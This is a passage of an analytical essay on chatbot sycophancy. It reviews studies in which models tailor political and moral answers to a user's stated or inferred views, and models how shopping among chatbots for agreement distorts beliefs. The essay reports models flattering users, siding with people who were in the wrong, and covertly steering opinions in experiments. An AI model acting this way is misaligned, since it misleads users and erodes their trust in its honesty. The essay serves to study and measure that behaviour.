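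People who receive answers that contradict their views may differ from those who don't, for instance because their views are more unusual. Researchers could account for this by comparing people who held the same view and asked the same question but happened to get different answers.

Such a study is feasible. If 4% of users ask elsewhere after an answer that agrees with them and 8% do after one that disagrees, detecting the difference with the customary 80% probability would take about 550 answers of each kind. If one query in fifty is about a contested question, researchers would need about 55,000 queries, which 1,000 people asking five a day would produce in 11 days. A real study would have to run longer, because several questions from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

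## How one chatbot can supply agreement without a switch

Perhaps people seldom take a contested question to a second chatbot because the first one has already agreed with them. A tenant could switch from ChatGPT to Grok to get a friendlier answer about rent control, but ChatGPT could also infer that the user rents and give that answer itself.

The toy formula for a chatbot's answer, $a = s + ku$, needs one change to cover this. A chatbot has only clues to a user's view $u$, so its answer depends on a guess, $\hat{u}$:

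$$a = s + k\hat{u}.$$

A very sycophantic chatbot that wrongly guesses the tenant's view gives an answer that would suit somebody else. It can base its guess on the question itself, earlier messages in the conversation, stored memory of past conversations, or custom instructions.

### Stating an identity

One sentence of self-description can change a model's answers a great deal. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the Political Compass, Pew's political typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. For any given question, only the asker's stated identity varied. Some prompts gave no identity, while others began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question",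 or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

When the asker stated no identity, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The table shows results for the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most. Its last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, in which the models also had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' (range across models) | Model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
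|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative cue moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one. Much of this difference may arise because the models' answers started closer to Democrats'. Using the midpoint of each range, the conservative cue flipped about 61% of the answers that had been closer to Democrats', and the progressive cue flipped about 58% of those that hadn't. By this rough count, the models accommodated both sides about equally.

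Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the starting point is partly sycophancy. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic, usually one who wanted the Democratic answer. If so, $\hat{u}$ isn't zero when the user says nothing, and the quizzes that place nearly every model on the left partly measure a response to an asker presumed to be liberal. I doubt this explains much of the lean, because presenting the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative cue did.

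The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view, which would be obedience more than sycophancy, though the distinction hardly matters to a user who wants agreement. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. They argue that it isn't the full explanation, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, whereas a model with a firm political leaning should have shifted little. But they tested only six models, and those furthest left also had the most room to move.

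A label is also a different clue from an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. They gave each model a description of the user's political type, a first-person argument for one side, both or neither. The models most swayed by the label weren't necessarily the most swayed by the argument. Together, the two clues generally moved answers by less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if both help the model guess the same thing. A label works only through a stereotype, so a landlord who favors rent control could get an answer tailored to the wrong view.

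### Views voiced earlier in the conversation

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support. More often they reveal their politics in passing. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) imitated this in a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations. Scripted users chatted with one of six models for seven messages and revealed their opinion on a topic. They then asked a plain question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded every answer. Because both were also among the six models tested, Timoneda checked that the main results held with either grader alone.

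The graders placed each answer on abortion between 0 (illegal in all cases) and 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that took no side counted as a refusal. The averages below exclude refusals and compare the group of users who got the most pro-choice answers with the group who got the least.

| Model | Refused | Highest group average | Lowest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
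| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.8 took a side in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else, while Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude gave some of those conservatives a liberal answer and others a conservative one.

A strongly liberal user who wants agreement on abortion therefore has no reason to leave GPT-5.5. A strongly conservative user has some reason to switch to Grok, because GPT-5.5 offers them a compromise, while Grok almost always opposes abortion when it takes a side in answering such users. But Grok takes a side in only about one answer in seven, so the conservative user might have to ask several times.

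All six models moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the refusals aren't due to an inability to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept their position whatever the user had said, and Grok conceded the most to climate skeptics. The models differed most on the contested topics, where Timoneda argues that developers have to choose between answering, agreeing and refusing, and that each choice has drawbacks.

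Grok was also the only model whose answers about gun control shifted with what users had said about abortion. An update can change how a chatbot accommodates users without the user doing anything. Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 no longer did. A liberal who had relied on Grok for agreement would have had a new reason to try other chatbots.

### Custom instructions and stored memory

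Users write custom instructions themselves, so they know these may affect the answers they get, whereas stored memory builds up in the background. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, compared the two in a small qualitative study of ChatGPT-4o. They gave the chatbot four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, through either custom instructions or memory, then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

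Both routes tilted the answers in similar ways. Accounts with Republican-sounding opinions got more about the economy and local matters, while accounts with Democratic-sounding opinions got more about democracy and global matters. A neutral account's answers most resembled those for the Democratic account with custom instructions, which fits Törnberg and Schimmel's finding about the default asker. With eight questions and so few accounts, some of these differences could be due to chance.

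Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found it difficult to get ChatGPT to remember an opinion. When they repeated their statements up to ten times, it stored nothing. After eight messages discussing abortion, it saved a summary of the user's position, and it then saved the next two opinions at once. But it saved nothing after eleven messages supporting gun rights. ChatGPT has since begun to draw on past conversations even when users haven't asked it to remember anything.

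Not every use of memory is sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" only when stored beliefs shape the answer to a question that should be answered neutrally. Whether rent control works is arguably such a question, but it is less clear that whether the tenant should vote for it is one, because a good answer depends on what the tenant cares about.

Real conversation histories give a better idea of what memory does. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US college students each sent a chatbot about 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then had several models answer new questions with and without this material. On personal advice, a memory profile distilled from the conversations increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini.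 GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Part of the increase may have been unrelated to the user, since Gemini's agreement rose by 9% even when the preceding conversation was synthetic.

On political topics, the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. Their history affected the rating only if the model had inferred their politics accurately, in which case the rating rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%. In the formula, a history that leaves $\hat{u}$ near zero can't produce much agreement, however large $k$ is.

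### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

The best field evidence comes from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, which tested memory in people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, blinded to the memory setting, scored each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans).

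ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so asking twice in each setting let the researchers subtract this ordinary variation from the difference between the two settings. This left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If answers to Democrats and Republicans each moved by that much, memory widened the gap between them by about 0.2 standard deviations.

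The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. This user's answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. A more typical case may be the Ohio Republican concerned about drug prices, whose answer went from −1.5, which favored the Democratic side, to a balanced 0 with memory on.

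The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. The researchers saw no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. These results are preliminary and may understate how much ChatGPT adapts. The voting questions stated a priority ("I care most about my cost of living") whether memory was on or off, so ChatGPT always had one clue to the user's values. Even with memory off, it often has access to a user's name and approximate location.

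### Simulated users who argued until the chatbot agreed

Another audit appears to show a much stronger effect. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks, from far left to far right, in conversations with ChatGPT-4o and Grok. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots converged towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users.

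The shift of 0.10 standard deviations and the 60–90% rate measure different things. The Princeton researchers compared answers to the same question to isolate the effect of memory. Bisbee and colleagues counted conversations that ended in agreement, including some in which the chatbot might have agreed with anyone. For example, one simulated conservative believed that immigration should be "legal, orderly, and aligned with national interest", which few chatbots would dispute.

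The simulated users also had instructions to persuade the chatbot and to stop once they thought they had succeeded. Persistence alone can then produce a high rate. If a chatbot has a chance $q$ of giving way in any one reply, the chance that it has done so within $n$ replies is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With an invented $q$ of 15%, ten replies bring this to 80%. The Princeton users asked their question and never argued. Timoneda cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question, so some of the gap between the audits probably reflects a real difference between arguing and asking.

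Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling, because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also scored the wording of users and ChatGPT in 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, using a scale from −1 to +1 based on choices such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker". For each point that a user's wording moved toward one party, ChatGPT's moved 0.32 points in the same direction, excluding conversations in which users had asked for a particular perspective. However, repeating someone's term is a weaker kind of agreement than taking their side.

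ChatGPT accommodated even persistent users less on some matters of fact. After the conversations, Bisbee and colleagues asked it whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election. It answered with a flat "no" in 60–70% of cases after talking to the most conservative users, compared with over 85% after talking to centrists and liberals. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said "no" nearly every time, regardless of which users it had talked to.

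The two audits also tested different versions of ChatGPT about nine months apart, so newer models may simply be less likely to yield. Still, someone who wants ChatGPT to agree with them would probably have more success arguing with it than relying on its memory.

### When adaptation replaces shopping

Personalization makes shopping unnecessary when it moves an answer at least as far towards the user as a switch would. Suppose the tenant, at $u = 0.8$, uses a chatbot with a slant of −0.1, and a rival gives everyone an answer of 0.4. If the tenant's chatbot estimates the tenant's view correctly, it matches the rival once $k$ reaches $(0.4 + 0.1)/0.8$, or about 0.63. If it mistakes the tenant for a mild supporter at 0.4, $k$ must reach 1.25.

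A stated party identity may well have an effect this large, since it moved all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested from one party's side to the other's on the survey questions. The tilt from ChatGPT's memory is almost certainly too small. Memory also can't help a user whose chatbot won't take a side. For now, a user who neither states their politics nor argues can still gain from a second chatbot.

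That may change as memory improves, and the resulting agreement would be harder to notice than agreement found by shopping. The tenant who went from ChatGPT to Gemini to Grok read an answer they disliked before they found one they liked, so they know that chatbots disagree and that they chose among them. A user whose first answer already agrees with them has seen no alternative. As Timoneda points out, someone who gets a balanced answer can't know that another user got a partisan one, because the difference shows only when their conversations are compared.

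Users may also be less wary. Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that people discount a chatbot's support because they expect it to take their side. Someone who has forgotten sharing their opinion in an earlier conversation, and hasn't mentioned it in the current one, may see no reason to discount the chatbot's support.

One remedy is to show users an answer that isn't tailored to them first. Cen, one of the MIT researchers who studied chatbots' answers about the 2024 election, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Users could then at least see the answer change, although a long conversation also gives them more chances to persuade the chatbot to agree with them.

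Users can run a version of this test by asking again with memory off, but they would learn little from one comparison. If the slant of answers follows a bell curve, then with a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, a random answer with memory on would favor the user's party more than a random answer with memory off about 53% of the time.

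## What an answer found by shopping does to beliefs

When the tenant finally gets a chatbot to agree about rent control, that answer is weaker evidence than if they had asked only one chatbot and it had agreed. One factual claim in the question is that rent caps have little effect on new building. Suppose each chatbot says yes to this claim 70% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A user who thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, asks one chatbot and gets a yes should raise that estimate to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%.

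Someone who was prepared to keep asking until a chatbot said yes learns less. If each chatbot says yes with probability $p$, then $n$ chatbots all say no with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one says yes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With four chatbots, the probability of at least one yes is $1 - 0.3^4 = 0.992$ if the claim is true and $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.870$ if it is false. Because the shopper was very likely to find a yes either way, knowing only that at least one of the four said yes should lift their confidence to 0.992/(0.992 + 0.870), or 53%. With ten chatbots, knowing that at least one said yes would barely change their confidence.

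Shopping among four fairly honest chatbots can have much the same effect as asking one sycophantic chatbot. A chatbot that says yes 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false also raises the user's confidence in the claim from 50% to 53%.

### Reading all four answers

A user who reads and counts every answer learns more from the same four chatbots than from one. Each yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each no halves them.

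| Answers | Confidence they justify | How often, if the claim is true | How often, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four yes | 90% | 24% | 3% |
| Three yes, one no | 73% | 41% | 15% |
| Two yes, two no | 43% | 26% | 35% |
| One yes, three no | 18% | 8% | 35% |
| Four no | 6% | 1% | 13% |

A shopper who stops at the first chatbot that agrees, and ignores any that disagreed before it, will be 64% confident whenever at least one of the four agrees. If the other three would all have disagreed, the full set of answers justifies only 18% confidence.

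Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false. A person who relies on one chatbot's answer will be right 65% of the time. The shopper, who accepts the claim if any of the four chatbots says yes, will be right 56% of the time. Someone who reads all four answers and accepts the claim only if at least three say yes will be right 74% of the time.

Stopping early does little damage if the user remembers the answers they disliked. A no followed by a yes justifies 47% confidence, slightly less than the user started with. A user who stops there and accepts the 47% is no worse off than someone who asked only one chatbot, though they miss the other two chatbots' answers.

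These figures apply only to the factual claim, not to whether the city *should* cap rents. On that question, a tenant who discards the unwelcome answers may miss an argument they hadn't considered, such as one about people still looking for a flat.

### When chatbots make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the chatbots are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the claim was true, one chatbot's answer would not help us predict another's. Shared training data weakens this assumption. If several providers train their models on the same web pages, and many of those pages misreport a study of rent caps, their chatbots may all repeat the mistake.

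Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence remains. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation $\varphi$ between two models' errors was 0.39, which Kohli converted into an equivalent number of independent models:

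$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varphi}.$$

The nine models work out to the equivalent of 2.2 independent models, and a user with four such chatbots would have the equivalent of 1.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar model designs as possible causes. But part of the correlation arises because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. If an unlikely event happens, almost every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they worked separately. Kohli's 0.39 is therefore a better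 guide, although it comes from sentence puzzles, which are very different from questions about rent control.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In a small test described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The paper concludes that agreement between different companies' models is not in itself evidence that they are right. That seems too strong, because in Kohli's results the nine models' majority answer was right 72% of the time overall but 91% of the time when they were unanimous. Agreement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the number of agreeing models suggests.

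Correlation also makes shopping harder. Suppose the four chatbots in the example all give one shared answer 39% of the time and answer independently otherwise, which makes the correlation between any two of them 0.39. Four yeses then justify 71% confidence instead of 90%. If the claim is false, the shopper finds at least one yes 69% of the time, down from 87%. Because a yes is harder to find, finding one justifies slightly more confidence, 56% instead of 53%.

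### How repeated filtering builds confidence

A shopper's confidence can grow quickly if they repeat the process. Suppose the tenant tests the claim about building three times, each time with new evidence, and asks the four independent chatbots until one says yes. If they count each yes at full value, they end up 84% confident, but three yeses found this way justify only 60% confidence. A false claim would get a yes in all three rounds 66% of the time, compared with 6% if the tenant had asked one chatbot each time.

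*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a similar process with one chatbot. In each round, the user voices a hypothesis. The chatbot then either reports evidence impartially or, with probability $\pi$, gives whatever report, true or not, will most increase the user's confidence in that hypothesis. A user who reasons perfectly logically but believes the chatbot is always impartial can become almost certain of something false.

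Unlike the user in this model, a shopper can see the filtering because they read the answers they rejected, so they could in principle correct for it. To do so, they would have to count an answer as evidence against their own view even though they had dismissed it as wrong.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that filtering can do harm even when every piece of evidence is accurate. If a chatbot chooses examples because they fit the user's hypothesis, a rational user who takes them for a fair sample grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people had to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An unmodified GPT model affected them the same way as a chatbot told to supply confirming examples. Another group saw random sequences that fit the true rule, some of which contradicted their expectations. A shopper who keeps only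 the answers that agree with them turns a mixed set of examples into a confirming one.

### Approval after a quarrel

No published study appears to have let people shop freely among different providers' chatbots and then measured their beliefs. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers assigned each person a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them.

On moral questions, the main evidence is the work of Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

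A person in the wrong therefore has about an even chance of approval from the first chatbot they ask. If four chatbots each approved 51% of the time and answered independently, the chance that at least one would approve would be $1 - 0.49^4$, or 94%. If their answers had the correlation of 0.39 from the earlier example, the chance would still be 77%. Newer models may approve less often than those tested in 2025.

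The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment to the original two, for a total of 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or said they were in the wrong. In the other, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

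| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply from an AI (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply presented as from an AI or a person (801) | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800) | +25% | −10% |

The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about invented ones. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and about 75% of those who got disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval.

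Approval made people trust the chatbot 6–9% more and made them 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. If they do return, a chatbot found by shopping could become the first one they ask next time. The researchers recorded only intentions right after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologized or came back.

Participants trusted the same reply more when they thought a person rather than an AI had written it, but it affected their judgment of the quarrel about equally either way. The reply had more influence on participants who saw the adviser as objective. This could make a chatbot that a user found by shopping for agreement especially influential, since people tend to overtrust sources that share their views.

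These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from approval. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version or group that used no chatbot, so the disapproving version may have shifted people as much as the approving one did. When the researchers tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

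This matters less for shopping than for other purposes. A person who rejects a disapproving chatbot and keeps an approving one is choosing between roughly the two replies that the researchers compared. But the shopper has read both replies, while each participant read only one. The disapproving reply might still bother the shopper afterwards, or finding a chatbot that disagrees with it might make them feel even more justified.

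### Agreement on political issues

Chatbots that agree with people on political questions make them slightly more extreme and more certain. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, others with a version told to question their views or with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

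Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.

The ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. Conlon and Schwardmann also read the study as finding no effect of standard models, and their own ordinary chatbot brought opposing decisions closer together. This seems to conflict with the hidden-rule experiment, in which an unmodified GPT model was as misleading as one told to confirm the user's guess. The difference may be due to the task, since someone who proposes a rule and asks for examples is likely to get examples that fit it, while a question about gun control tends to prompt arguments on both sides.

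The null result matters for shopping because shoppers mostly encounter ordinary models without special instructions. A user who gets a fairly balanced answer from one provider and a slightly friendlier one from another has probably not seen anything as one-sided as the validating chatbot in these experiments. Shopping should have a larger effect when users demand a verdict, because chatbots differ most then.

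In a third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. They found that one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. According to Iyer, validating and disagreeing chatbots had similar effects on extremity when neither gave facts. A shopper who keeps a well-documented answer in favor of rent control may therefore change their beliefs more than one who keeps an answer that only validates them, even though the well-documented answer looks like better research.

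Participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. This perception gives shoppers an innocent-sounding reason to discard an unwelcome answer. In the four-chatbot example, a user who dismisses every "no" as biased is left with only the "yes" answers, but may feel they rejected the others for being unreliable rather than unwelcome.

Users can also misread an answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a controlled experiment, found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. People who didn't respond as expected had often misunderstood which side the answer supported, and this mistake was more likely when the answer sounded unsure. A tenant might therefore mistake a hedged answer about rent control for agreement and stop asking other chatbots.

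### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues back

The best evidence on how much a chatbot's slant sways its regular users is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

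Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the other side. The open conversation moved them 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

The hidden arguments had little effect mainly because people rarely encountered them. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third had seen basic income mentioned. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, the effect per person reached would be only about 0.057 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, since the chatbot could bring up basic income at most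 once per conversation.

So a tenant who moves to Grok for its views on housing probably won't change their mind much about subjects they never discuss with it. That is reassuring about everyday influence, but the experiment covered one issue over eight weeks, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect over several years or on users who talk about politics every day.

The small figure doesn't apply to the question that made the tenant switch. Someone who shops for agreement has raised the subject themselves, so their conversation is closer to the open one. The researchers saw that this matters in an earlier test, when they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version told to present social media favorably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

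The open conversation also went against people's views, as the tenant's first answer did. An ordinary chatbot isn't designed to change anyone's mind, so its effect should be smaller than 0.36, but the unwelcome answer may still have moved the tenant a little before they looked for another. Shopping could then partly restore their original view instead of making it more extreme. To find out, researchers would have to measure a person's belief before the first answer, after it, and after the shopping.

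## Whether competition rewards agreement or accuracy

A tenant who leaves ChatGPT over its answer about rent control gives OpenAI a reason to change that answer. Whether OpenAI would make it more accurate or more agreeable depends on what tenants reward, and economists have modeled both cases. These theoretical models predict what companies would do under certain assumptions about how companies and users behave, so their value depends on how well those assumptions match real behavior.

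### Newspapers that compete for divided readers

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like news that confirms their beliefs, and that newspapers can slant a story without printing anything false. In its example, the unemployment rate rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and gives the new rate but not the old one. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and reports only that unemployment rose by 0.2 points.

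Suppose the facts point to $d$, a reader believes $b$, and the paper prints $n$. Apart from the price, the reader's enjoyment falls by

$$h(n-d)^2 + c(n-b)^2,$$

where $h$ is the reader's dislike of slant and $c$ is their taste for confirmation. The story that suits this reader best is

$$n = \frac{h}{h+c}\,d + \frac{c}{h+c}\,b.$$

The weight on $b$ plays the same role as $k$, the sycophancy term in the toy formula for chatbots. If a reader cares four times as much about accuracy as about confirmation, their ideal story still lies a fifth of the way from the facts to their belief.

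If readers have no preference for news that confirms their beliefs, newspapers print the facts, and competition only lowers the price. If all readers share the same belief, competition still lowers the price but doesn't change the slant, because every newspaper does best by printing the same slanted story. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as an example, since most readers in a country may hold the same view of a rival power.

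When readers disagree, a monopolist newspaper aims for the middle to keep both sides, provided they aren't too far apart. Two competing newspapers move away from each other instead. Suppose readers' views are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and readers care equally about accuracy and having their views confirmed. If the facts are neutral, a monopolist prints 0, while the competitors print −0.75 and 0.75. Even the most extreme readers, at −1 and 1, would have preferred −0.5 and 0.5 respectively.

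The newspapers stay this far from the middle because of prices. A newspaper that moves towards the middle wins some of its rival's readers, but the two also become more alike and start to undercut each other. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan compares them to two sellers on a beach. If both stand in the center, they can compete only on price, but a seller at the far end can charge more to people who don't want to walk.

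This part of the model fits free chatbots poorly. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that their results depend on price competition. If two chatbots are free and everyone uses the one closer to their own views, both providers do best in the middle. The model is a stronger reason to expect partisan chatbots among those that charge for access.

Readers who compare newspapers get a much more accurate picture than those who read only one. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about rent caps, six favorable and four unfavorable. One paper omits two of the unfavorable facts, and the other omits three of the favorable ones. Someone who reads both sees all ten. If both papers slanted the same way, the second would add little, because they would tend to omit the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does, at least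 for what they call a "conscientious reader".

A tenant who throws away the answers they dislike is not such a reader. Chatbots, unlike the papers in the model, also sometimes invent facts, so combining two chatbots' answers can add errors as well as fill gaps.

Personalization weakens the remedy further. If a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's views, each user is like an audience that shares one belief. Although Mullainathan and Shleifer don't discuss this case, their result for shared beliefs implies that competition would leave the slant in place. Two sycophantic chatbots would omit the same facts when answering the tenant, who might learn more by asking one of them again while posing as a landlord.

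### Providers whose biases offset each other

The most optimistic model, from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), assumes that providers want to steer their users. In one example, drug companies sponsor medical chatbots. Each sponsor wants patients to recover but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drugs. No single chatbot can be trusted, but the sponsors are biased toward different drugs.

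The model requires that the user's interests be roughly a non-negative mix of the providers' interests. Let $u(a,y)$ be how good action $a$ is for the user when the truth is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be how good it is for provider $i$. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $C$, such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + C - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every possible truth. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best mix misses the user's interests.

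In a two-provider example, a city votes on rent caps. A voter wants to vote yes if caps would leave construction unharmed and no if they would reduce it, and the two are equally likely. One provider wants a yes vote and the other wants a no. Each values a correct vote at 1 and a vote for its own side at 2, so each cares more about winning than about the voter. But the voter always picks one side, so the average of the providers' interests is the voter's interest plus a constant, which satisfies the condition exactly.

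Now suppose both chatbots favor yes, recommending it whenever it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. A voter who follows this advice votes yes 80% of the time and is right 70% of the time. If either provider switches to honest recommendations, the voter moves to that provider's chatbot and is always right.

| | Both chatbots favor yes | One becomes honest |
|---|---|---|
| Voter is right | 70% | 100% |
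| Payoff of the provider that wants yes | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Payoff of the provider that wants no | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The provider that wants "no" votes gains 0.9 from honesty, so it will switch, while the other provider loses 0.3. Because the providers' biases cancel, the changes in their payoffs must add up to twice the voter's improvement. So whenever honesty would help the voter, at least one provider gains by offering it.

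If both providers wanted yes votes, neither would switch to honesty, because each would lose 0.3 by doing so. This could be a problem in politics, since most major models lean left in tests. But a model's slant is poor evidence of how its provider wants people to vote.

Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In any equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing only its own chatbot, the user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model, with a shortfall of at most $2\varepsilon$. This holds for a user who tries all the chatbots and then picks one. Under further conditions, it also holds for a user who consults them all.

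They also tested whether such mixes exist. In one test, the target was a language model's ratings of 1,000 moral scenarios, made under instructions to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. One hundred rewordings of those instructions served as imperfect providers, and the best mix of them had an error about 52% lower than the best single one. For films, where the target was real people's average ratings, the error was about 75% lower. These conditions are favorable because differences caused by wording are partly random and tend to cancel out, while differences caused by companies' commercial or political interests might not. In simulations of small markets, adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably.

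### What the optimistic result assumes

The result depends on users choosing the chatbot that most improves their decisions. Suppose instead that the voter favors caps and prefers whichever chatbot agrees with them. The provider that wants yes votes can then recommend yes every time and keep the voter, even if its rival gives honest recommendations. The voter will be right only half the time.

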